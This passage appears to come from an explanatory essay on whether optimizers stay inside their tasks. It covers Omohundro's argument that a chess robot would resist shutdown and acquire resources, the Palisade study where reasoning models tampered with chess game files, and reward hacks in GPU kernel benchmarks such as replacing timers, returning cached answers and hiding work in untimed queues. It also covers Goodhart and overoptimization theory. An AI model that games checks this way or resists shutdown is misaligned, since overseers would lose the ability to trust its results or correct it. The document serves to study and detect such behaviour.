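Some of Arbital's ways to win a real-world game of chess need much less than a radio. One is to make a move especially likely to fool this particular opponent. The move is legal, so the player needs only better knowledge of human psychology, and most chess players would call this good play. Other ways include drugging the opponent, bribing them with candy or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. These require physical arms, money or some other way to affect the room. A program whose outputs are all legal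 moves might learn the first method, but it couldn't use the others.

Because of this richness, Arbital proposes that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they can't foresee all the strategies of a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, unless its options are extremely simple. The exception it gives is a system that can only answer questions about what follows from a standard set of mathematical axioms. On this view, a list of known levers can't show that a domain is closed, because a smarter system may find one nobody has listed.

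That is a reasonable caution about superintelligence, but it doesn't mean that every computer program has a usable lever. AlphaZero's calculations change the currents in its chips, and those currents produce faint radio waves. The waves are as useless to AlphaZero as the pebble's pull on the moon until it can control them through its choice of moves, predict what they could do and find a receiver that affects the result.

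### Omohundro's chess robot

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, used chess to argue that a seemingly harmless goal could lead to dangerous behaviour. Omohundro (2008) claimed that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He also presented the argument in a talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009).

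*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, explains that a chess-playing robot would adopt the goal of getting more computers and money, because it needs computers to run its algorithms and money would buy it chess books and lessons from tutors. Copies of the robot in different places would make the loss of any one of them less serious. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues more simply that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is turned off.

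Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this logic, but some members of his audiences have shouted at him about it. People disagree partly about which machines the argument describes. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog at Utrecht University, treats it as a claim about existing kinds of AI systems. On that reading, the argument is wrong about AlphaZero, which pursued wins through 44 million games and had no means of seeking anything else.

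The argument needs a robot with several features that AlphaZero lacks. Its goal must depend on real events after the current move, such as whether it will play again tomorrow. A system that only has to choose the best move in a given position loses nothing if someone turns it off afterwards. The robot must also represent itself as a machine with a power switch, and understand that computers and money would help it play. It must be able to act on this knowledge, for example by sending messages, running programs on other machines or paying people. If the robot lacks any of these features, the goal of winning no longer leads it to steal a computer.

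More computing power improves the score only by improving the moves, so its value shrinks as the robot's play approaches perfection. With twice the time, Stockfish 14 won only 53.4% of the points against itself. A robot of that strength would gain little by breaking into a second computer. Returns from honest work and from the stolen computer diminish together, because both improve the score only through better moves, so diminishing returns alone don't make the robot turn to theft.

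Bribing the referee is different because it could turn a draw into a win however good the robot's moves had become. If the robot's goal is to win games, the levers that bypass the board should therefore gain the most in relative value as its chess improves. A bribe achieves nothing if the goal is to play good chess, as in Omohundro's one-sentence version, but a longer life would still let the robot play more chess.

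Small rewards would not necessarily stop the robot either, if it maximizes its expected score like the cauldron-filling system and loses nothing by acting. Omohundro's argument is strongest for a system like this, which has many actions to choose from and a goal it can always pursue further.

### A chess game with a terminal

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested something closer to the robot. They told language models to beat Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, and gave them a terminal on the computer that ran the game. The models could enter moves normally, but they could also inspect and change files. None had a realistic chance of beating Stockfish by playing chess.

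The researchers counted attempts to win by interfering with the game's software or its stored data. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of its games and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried it in more than a tenth of its games but never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They were the only models in the study's initial results that tried this without a hint. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

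The terminal gave the models a way to affect the recorded result, and some tried it. Most attempts failed, including about five in six of o1-preview's, so the terminal was not yet a reliable lever for that model.

The study is limited evidence about diminishing returns. The models' honest efforts had almost no chance of success from the first move, so there was no period of steady improvement before the models switched. Even an unreliable lever could immediately offer a better return than honest play. To find a switch point, an experiment would have to vary the opponent's strength and the available effort while keeping the files equally easy to reach.

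The instructions also leave some doubt about what the models did wrong. The researchers asked the models to win but did not say they had to use legal moves. They also told the models to start by exploring their environment, which made the game's files easier to notice. Most people would take "beat a chess engine" to mean beating it at chess, but a model might have read the exercise as a computer security puzzle. This ambiguity weakens the case that the models knowingly broke a rule. It matters less to the narrower finding that a chess task with a terminal is an open task environment, where models sometimes use what they find.

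### What closes a domain

Chess was the same game in all three cases. What differed was the system around it.

| | AlphaZero | Omohundro's robot | Language model with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Legal moves | Moves, and ways to get computers and money | Moves and computer commands |
| Score or goal | Result of the final position under the rules | Good chess, now and in future | A win against the engine |
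| Training world | Simulated games against itself | Not specified | Large amounts of text, and further training on tasks |
| What it models | The board and the rules | Chess, itself and its surroundings | Chess, files, programs and much else |

The available actions and the scoring rule determine whether a domain is closed. If a language model can only choose from a list of legal moves, and its score depends only on the board, it cannot bribe anyone, even if it can explain bribery in detail.

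The score matters because it determines which effects of a move count. A chess program scored by spectators' ratings, like the translation system rated by its readers, might learn to play reckless attacks that impress beginners. A word game or puzzle can also open through a change in the available moves, with the score unchanged, if its designers give the player access to a file system.

A system's training environment and knowledge affect whether it will find and use an available way to change the result from outside the game. AlphaZero's simulator contained no referees, so training could not have rewarded it for influencing one. If engineers had added an action that could overwrite the file recording the result, the domain would have been open even though the program had no concept of a file. AlphaZero might have tried the action by chance, received a win and learned to repeat it. A language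 model could find the same action with far less trial and error because it already knows what files are for.

Restricting the list of actions helps, but someone still has to check what each action can affect. For example, if an unusually long game crashes the opponent's program and the tournament awards the win to whichever program is still running, a program can win by prolonging the game with legal moves. Those moves affect the opponent's software as well as the board, so the domain is no longer closed.

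## Whether gains inside a domain run out, and whether the optimizer then stops

Perfect play limits the score in a board game. In other tasks, the speed of a machine or chance sets the limit. Some tasks have no known limit, and an optimizer may have something to gain even after it finishes a task.

### How fast a program can run

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can do only so many calculations per second and move only so many bytes per second to and from its memory. A program therefore takes at least

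T = max(calculations ÷ peak calculation rate, bytes moved ÷ peak memory speed).

The roofline model estimates the least time a program can take from a chip's calculation speed and memory speed. *CUDABench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written GPU code, illustrates it with a chip that can do 37.4 trillion calculations and move 696 billion bytes per second. Adding two lists of 100 million numbers means moving 1.2 billion bytes, which takes this chip at least 1.7 milliseconds. The additions take less than 0.003 milliseconds, so memory speed sets the limit. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns moves the same number of bytes, but the standard method needs 2 trillion calculations, which take at least 53 milliseconds, so calculation speed sets the limit.

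Ordinary code runs much slower than this limit allows. *SOLAR* (2026) describes a tool for calculating such limits and compares them with standard code in PyTorch, a popular AI programming library. The PyTorch code took 4.3 times as long as the calculated minimum for single operations and 54.6 times as long for larger parts of AI models.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, turned the bound into a score for AI agents. Their benchmark, from the chip company Nvidia, has 235 problems, each of which asks for a fast *kernel*, a program that carries out one operation or a short series of them on a GPU. The score is

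S = (B − T) / ((K − T) + (B − T)),

where K is the kernel's running time, B is the running time of a baseline program and T is the hardware bound. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching the bound scores 1. If the bound is ten times as fast as the baseline, doubling the baseline's speed raises the score from 0.5 to 0.69. Doubling it again gives 0.86, and a third doubling gives 0.97.

Nvidia's own agents reached a median score of 0.732 against the ordinary PyTorch code. Their solutions then became the baseline, so later entrants had to beat them to score more than 0.5. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. In November 2026 the system led three of the benchmark's public rankings, with average scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. Returns diminished quickly. By Amazon's own timings, between 73%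 and 85% of the total improvement on each group of problems came in the first 15% of the run.

There was still room for a fourfold speedup at a score of 0.91, which looks close to the ceiling. In that ranking, Amazon's kernels ran about 9 times as fast as the baseline, and perfect kernels would run about 38 times as fast. Because the benchmark's score flattens out at high speeds, Qu and colleagues rewarded their agents for speed instead for most of the run. Whether a task counts as saturated can therefore depend on which measure the optimizer is improving.

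It also depends on the budget. *Warpline* (2026) tested three agent set-ups with a fixed budget on ten problems from the same benchmark. Their kernels reached only 14.5% to 18.1% of the speed the hardware bound allows.

### Timing exploits far below the limit

The record of cheating on GPU code doesn't fit the idea that agents turn to outside levers only when they run out of honest improvements. If they did, the first cheats should have come from agents close to the hardware limit.

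In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. A Twitter user then found that the system had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in some cases, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana admitted this in a statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, on the technology site Hackster.

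When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model for a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the grader had already calculated. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a timer that measured only work in the GPU's main queue. In 82 of 250 cases, the AI-written code put work in other queues, which the timer missed, and the full set of 250 appeared to run 18 times as fast as the original.

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their agents' submissions, or 14.5%, as reward hacks. The most common hack, found in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the problem required. Like the GSO patches that skipped necessary checks, this hack stays entirely inside the program. Another 3.3% replaced the functions that measured the time, which is clearly an outside lever. In 2.5%, the code moved work to other queues that the timer didn't measure, and in 1.6% it saved the answer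 during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run.

Most of these agents still had room for large honest improvements in principle, but they may not have been able to make them. *Kevin* (2025), which trained language models to write kernels, reports that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model. If a model can't write a correct kernel, a hacked one may be the only attempt that earns any reward, so training reinforces it. The researchers switched to a more capable model for this reason, but it still found shortcuts. When the task was to combine several operations into one fast kernel, it combined the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones to the existing library.

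One of Amazon's kernels shows that a shortcut can also appear while honest work is still producing gains. From step 3 to step 155 of its development, about a third of the run, successive versions timed several variants of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. The developers later classed this as a reward hack and banned it. Removing it lowered the speed by 6%, which further work soon recovered. The agents had no rule against the method when they adopted it, so this is weak evidence of deliberate cheating.

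A hardware bound can help people catch such exploits. Lin and colleagues treat any result faster than the bound as a sign that either the bound or the submission needs checking. Speed-up over a baseline is a less reliable sign of an exploit. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times came from kernels that returned stored answers, yet one of the Amazon kernels that passed every check was 1,062 times as fast as its baseline. The bound also doesn't expose a hack whose apparent gain is modest. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tightened an older benchmark's tests and had two language models audit the 453 kernels that still seemed faster than standard code, which confirmed six more hacks.

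### Forecasts that change the outcome

Chance limits gains in a different way. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, one in which 70% repay their loans and another in which 30% do. If the bank knows only which group a borrower belongs to, its best forecasts are 70% and 30%. The average squared error, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0, is then 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Always forecasting 50% would give an error of 0.25.

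More computing power can't bring the error below 0.21, but new information could, such as employment records that showed which borrowers were about to lose their jobs. That would be a gain inside the domain. Without such information, the error can fall further only if the forecast changes what happens.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts of this kind. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the mathematics with a biased coin, and the same formulas apply to the two groups of borrowers. Suppose that whenever the bank's forecast moves away from 50%, the true repayment rate moves a fifth as far in the same direction. If the forecast is 0.5 + t for the better group and 0.5 − t for the other, the average squared error is

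0.25 − 0.4t + 0.6t².

| How the bank sets its forecast | Forecast for the better group | Share who then repay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the original repayment rate | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrains until forecasts match outcomes | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Chooses the lowest possible error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

All three errors are below 0.21 because the forecasts make borrowers' behaviour more predictable. The forecast with the lowest error gives borrowers an 83% chance of repaying, when 77% will repay. This exaggeration lowers the error because it makes outcomes easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

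Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to this exaggeration. The bank starts with a forecast of 70%, sees that 74% repay, changes its forecast to 74%, sees that 74.8% repay, and so on until forecast and outcome meet at 75%. Each time, it fits the latest data without considering how a different forecast would have changed that data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that retraining can settle on a forecast without accounting for that forecast's influence on outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the two ways of lowering the error "learning" and "steering". To find the 83% forecast, the bank would have to try different forecasts on different borrowers and compare the resulting errors, or work out in advance how its forecast affects repayment.

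### Do recommender systems steer their users?

A system that recommends posts or films has to predict what its users will like. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that such a system can predict people better if it makes them more predictable. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a system has a direct incentive to do this if its training rewards long-term results, since users whose tastes are easy to satisfy will keep producing good ones. That paper tested ways of estimating changes in users' tastes on simulated users, so it doesn't establish how often real companies' systems cause them.

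Laboratory experiments support one step in the argument. Jesse Bockstedt and colleagues showed volunteers a system's predictions of how much they would like certain jokes, then asked for their own ratings. Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* reports that the predictions biased the ratings, and that precise numbers biased them more than stars or a thumbs-up did. If a company judges its predictions by such ratings, displaying a prediction makes it look more accurate.

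Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from a working platform in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12. Their party loyalties didn't measurably change.

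Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect.

The results show that the feed can change its users' opinions and that the change can outlast the feed, but not that X's algorithm used this effect to raise engagement. People may have found the selected posts more interesting, with the change in their views as a side effect. To find out whether the algorithm had an outside lever, researchers would need to measure how much of the extra engagement came from the changed opinions, and check whether training had favoured posts that changed them.

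### New ideas can restart the curve

Much valuable work has no known ceiling. Mathematicians will not run out of theorems to prove, and a new proof often supplies methods that make other problems easier. In algorithm design, a new idea can lower a limit that seemed to come from the hardware. The 53-millisecond limit for multiplying two large matrices assumed the standard method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in blocks using seven multiplications where the standard method needs eight. Using his method once lowers the limit to about 47 milliseconds on the same chip, and using it again within the blocks lowers the limit further.

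AI agents also find improvements of this kind. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up whole programs, reports that some gains came from using the mathematical structure of a particular problem. In one task, this structure made it possible to solve the equations directly.

Amazon's system made similar advances. One of its kernels had reached 9.7 times the baseline's speed when the controlling agent ordered a redesign of the kernel's central operation. The first attempt ran at 1.5 times the baseline's speed, and the next at 7.1. A third agent then combined the new design with the best kernel found so far and reached 14, and later versions reached 27. The redesign may have mattered less than these gains suggest, because the best kernel that wasn't derived from it reached 25.

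If good ideas keep arriving, the return on honest work may never stay low long enough to make an outside lever attractive. More capable systems may also have such ideas more often, which would further delay the switch to outside levers as AI improves. Results from late 2026 support this objection. In November, Amazon's kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as baselines that other AI agents had already optimized. Nvidia had published those baselines in March, and a forecast at that time that the gains were almost exhausted would have been badly wrong.

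Still, a domain can be inexhaustible while a task within it offers little more before the deadline. In the earlier example, the optimizer's work has earned 95 of 100 points after 30 units of effort, and its lever earns half a point per unit. Suppose that 10 more units of thought would certainly produce an idea that opens up another 100 points, with the same diminishing returns as before. With fewer than about 10.5 units left, the optimizer gains more from the lever. With more time, it should look for the idea. If the search has only a one-in-ten chance of success, it is worthwhile only when at least about 18 units remain.

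An optimizer that considers only the next step may miss an idea like Amazon's redesign even when it has enough time, just as it may miss a lever outside the task that takes effort to discover. The redesign would have looked like a mistake after its first test. The system could recover because it kept every correct kernel, including the slow ones, and let later agents build on any of them. An agent with no such record and a short deadline might find it easier to tamper with the timer than to pursue a redesign.

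More time can therefore make outside levers less attractive if the optimizer uses it to develop better ideas. But each idea also has diminishing returns. In the numerical example, returns from the new idea fall to half a point per unit after another 30 units of work, and the optimizer then turns to the outside lever unless it can find another idea with a reasonable amount of work.

### Why a finished task may not end the search

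People often keep pushing an optimizer to improve after it has made most of its gains. If Amazon's controlling agent finished with more than ten minutes and some of its budget left, the surrounding program restarted it. Qu and colleagues note that the late improvements were small in score but decided many of the rankings for individual problems. A competitor that is slightly behind has a reason to keep working, even if each improvement is worth little to the program's users.

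The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent might keep working toward a goal it has apparently reached, even if nobody asked it to. *Superintelligence 12*, from an online reading group on the book, illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, because it might have miscounted or its camera might be faulty. More cameras, computers and better protection for the paperclips could reduce the remaining doubt, so the agent might keep acquiring them. Bostrom calls this *infrastructure profusion*.

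An agent may keep checking its work for much the same reason that the system in the cauldron example keeps building helpers to keep the cauldron full. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each further check halves the remaining chance of failure. The first check raises its probability of success from 0.99 to 0.995, the second to 0.9975 and the third to 0.99875. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If the agent gets no reward for stopping and no penalty for checking, it never has a reason to stop.

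A small penalty for each check changes this. If success is worth 1,000 points and each check subtracts 0.1 points, the agent makes six checks and stops. If success is worth a million points, a thousand times as much, it makes 16, only ten more. But the penalty has this effect only if the agent counts it. An agent that pays for its electricity may stop early, while one that runs its checks on other people's computers may treat them as free.

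Bostrom's scenario also assumes a very powerful agent. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains that the argument concerns an AI with a decisive advantage over all other intelligences. A weaker agent that could only recount its paperclips would just waste a little time.

Neural network training has a weaker version of the same tendency. A model that passes 99% of its tests fails 100 times in 10,000 attempts, and training can use those failures to change it. At 99.99% it fails only once in 10,000 attempts, so training has far fewer failures to use. Training also ends when the engineers switch it off, and it cannot restart itself.

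### Good enough, and out of time

One alternative to maximizing is *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. A satisficing agent might look for any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing ten paperclips and stop when it finds one, such as making ten paperclips and counting them once.

Taking over a factory would also meet the threshold, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the modest plan. Its choice depends on the order in which it considers the plans, so its designers would have to make sure that simple, harmless ones came first. A satisficer can also fall short of its threshold, like the coding agent stuck just below its speed target. If honest work gives a 94% chance of success, tampering with the counter gives 96%, and the threshold lies between them, only tampering is good enough.

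A hard limit on effort stops the agent whether or not there is more to gain. In the earlier example, a limit of 25 units would end the work before the switch point at 30, with 92 points earned instead of 95. The company would lose only three points of honest improvement by keeping the agent from using the lever.

But to choose that limit, the company would need to know roughly where the switch point is. A limit in hours also becomes looser as agents get faster, because they do more work in each hour. And the agent must be unable to extend its time or start another program that continues after it has stopped, or the limit becomes another thing outside the task that the agent can act on.

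### Drexler's case for strong optimization

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that stronger optimization can make a system safer. He writes that the usual fears concern open-ended goals and weak limits on resources. But a task can have boundaries in space, time and scope, and its score can penalize resource use and effects outside the task. Under those conditions, a better-optimized system does less that isn't part of its job.

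Drexler compares this with engineering, where designing a vehicle well for one purpose makes it worse at others. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Knowledge and planning that don't help with the task take up memory and computing time, so optimization removes them. On his account, well-optimized components would have no spare capacity to plan for world domination.

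This directly challenges the idea that more pressure pushes a system out of its domain. Its weakness is that an outside lever may be the most efficient way to get the score. A kernel that returns a stored answer uses far less time than one that does the calculation, so a penalty on resource use favors it even more. Such a penalty will remove irrelevant abilities but not a useful lever. To remove the lever, the score must also penalize its effect outside the task, which someone has to foresee and measure.

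Drexler suggests that AI models trained to predict human approval could help identify unwanted effects. An optimizer might then find actions that the model wrongly predicts people would approve of, so the model would have to remain reliable under the same optimization pressure as the score it protects. Drexler also acknowledges that some services are risky because of what they are meant to do. One example is XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. Holding people's attention is part of that task, so penalizing effects outside the task would not limit it.

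Bostrom's argument requires an agent that cares about every small increase in its chance of success, has powerful ways to achieve one, and gives almost no weight to side effects. Drexler must assume that developers can define the boundaries of a task correctly, penalize the effects that matter, and keep the system from changing those penalties. Today's coding agents don't fully fit either description. They usually have a definite task and a limited budget, as Drexler recommends, but their scores don't automatically include a penalty for tampering. Nvidia added one by giving detected hacks no credit. It learned which exploits to look for partly by watching its own agents use them, and it still has people review any kernel that might become a new baseline, because new exploits keep appearing.

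## What theory predicts as optimization pressure grows

When an optimizer raises a score, part of the increase may be real improvement and part may not. To separate the two, write the measured score as

U = V + X,

where V is the quality people want and X is everything else that moves the score. When an agent speeds up a program, X includes random variation in the timing, gaps in the tests and tampering with the timer. A faster processor that the company wants is an outside lever, but it adds to V.

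### Where the score comes from above a ceiling

Suppose V cannot exceed some value M. A score above t then requires

X > t − M.

If a chip lets a program run at most 40 times as fast as before, then at least 60 of a measured 100-times speed-up must come from something other than real speed. This is arithmetic, so it holds for every optimizer. Once V has reached M, all further gains come from X.

The ceiling doesn't determine what happens to V. The program measured at a 100-fold speedup might really be 40 times as fast, with a faulty timer accounting for the rest, or no faster than before.

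Without a ceiling, quality (V) and error (X) can grow together. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider the case where V and X are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of score brings an average of σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) points of quality, where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of V and X. If σ_V is three times σ_X, each extra point of score brings an average of 0.9 points of quality, however high the score.

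### How rare large errors are

Suppose each attempt at a task is equally likely to be good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), and someone keeps only the attempts whose score reaches a threshold. The table gives the share of kept attempts that are good, for three distributions of X.

| Threshold | Standard normal | Exponential, P(X > x) = e^(−x) | Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
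| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.73 | 0.505 |

To reach a threshold of 4, a bad attempt needs an error of at least 4, while a good one needs only 3. Under the normal distribution, an error of at least 3 is about 43 times as likely as an error of at least 4, so nearly all the attempts that pass are good. Under the power law, an error above 99 is only 2% more likely than an error above 100, so at a threshold of 100 the share of good attempts among those that pass has fallen almost back to half, its level without selection. The exponential lies between them, because one point of quality always makes an attempt 2.7 times as likely to pass.

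Even in the normal case, average quality soon barely rises as the threshold increases. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 increases average quality by about 0.02 and average error by almost 4.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes. Their Theorems 5 and 6 assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. Theorem 5 covers errors with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. It requires X to be subexponential: if the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them almost certainly supplied nearly all of it. It also requires the tail of V to be sufficiently lighter than that of X, so that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) falls to zero for some p greater than 1. Then

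E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected attempts returns to what it was without selection. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. "Catastrophic" means that all the benefit of optimization disappears, not that the result is worse than the starting point.

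Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail falls very fast, so that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. If V also has no upper bound, then

E[V | X + V > t] → ∞ as t → ∞.

Normal errors satisfy this condition, but exponential errors don't. The theorem requires V to be unbounded, which limits what it implies about a saturated task. The good attempts in the table are worth at most 1, so the best possible outcome there is that quality reaches its ceiling and stays there while the score rises.

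*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes. Goodhart's law is benign if optimization stays useful, weak if it becomes useless, and strong if it lowers quality. The outcome gets worse as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

An editable timer could easily produce a heavy tail, because most of an agent's changes to the machine shift the reading by a few per cent, while a successful edit to the timer can shift it without limit.

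### When errors depend on quality

Error and quality are unlikely to be independent when an agent has limited effort. A day spent on the timer leaves less time for the algorithm, so large errors will tend to come with low quality.

Even when errors have light tails, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality if the errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality V follows a standard normal distribution. The error X is normal with a spread of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. But very high scores almost always come from mediocre attempts with large errors, because quality that high is much rarer than errors that large. Kwa and colleagues say that the average quality of the selected attempts tends to 0. The correct limit is 1, because mediocre attempts with V near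 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, average quality stalls, whereas with independent light-tailed errors it would have grown without limit.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude, more reassuringly, that dependence between the goal and the error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. The example above shows that this can't be true of average quality for every kind of dependence. When the error has a heavy tail, they too find a case in which further optimization does harm.

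### Staying close to the original model

Developers often penalize a language model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that this penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed.

The KL penalty restrains more extreme hacks less, because the model can use them less often and still raise its average score by the same amount. Suppose a model's scores follow the power law in the table, so one response in a million scores above 1,000. If training makes such responses appear once in a hundred, the average score rises by about 20 points at a KL divergence of 0.08. If training instead raises the frequency of scores above a million from one in a trillion responses to one in 100,000, the average again rises by about 20 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015. For comparison, picking the better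 of two responses produces a divergence of 0.19.

With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available *reward models*, neural networks trained to predict which responses people prefer, and found scores that look light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that would fool one of the models. Using the most effective input they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might find inputs that fool the model more.

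Picking the best of n responses is safer in this respect, because it can make any response at most n times as likely. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million response has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward from this method grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how much the score can be inflated, though any share of the score could still be error.

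### Curves that rise and then fall

Measuring real quality at every stage of optimization would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on the results. They then optimized language models against a proxy and checked the gold score.

They used two methods, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

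- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = e^(α/β − 1).

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly.

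If the proxy's errors were normal and independent of quality, quality would keep rising, but these curves eventually fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces responses unlike any the proxy learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy rewards length even when answers become absurdly long. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suggest that error and quality are dependent. The two explanations are compatible, because excessive length can both increase the proxy's error and make the answer worse.

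The language models in these experiments could only write responses and could not alter the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models can manipulate it. The curves therefore describe how an optimizer exploits the mistakes of a fixed evaluator, but they don't predict when an agent would start to interfere with its evaluator.

### How later work revised the curves

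*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to their bound. With C comparisons, of which each prompt can use a fraction that depends on p, the share of all possible responses relevant to it, the gain in true quality satisfies

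Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pC)}).

If 2pC is 1,000, optimization can gain at most 3.7σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 4.3σ, and doubling the original limit to 7.4σ would take a billion times as many. Developers should therefore let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the data. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward grew about this slowly. The bound flattens without falling, so it limits the gain from extra pressure but doesn't imply that quality will decline.

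Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories that a second language model judged, and found that the larger models peaked earlier when the judge reasoned before giving a verdict. A model with 8 billion parameters peaked near training step 130 and one with 4 billion near step 320, while two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. With a judge that answered immediately, the largest model was still improving at step 450. The earlier peaks don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' result, since a larger model may move further from its starting point in each step.

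A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer to optimize against. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, the model trained with immediate judges reached a higher peak rating. The reference was also a language model, and its ratings may include errors. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the model's highest-rated stage had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best stories from the two groups of models, it preferred those from the models trained with immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

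In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine the extreme of optimization pressure, where an agent knows its environment and fully optimizes a fixed score based on outcomes. In one example, an agent manages an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by changing the simulator.

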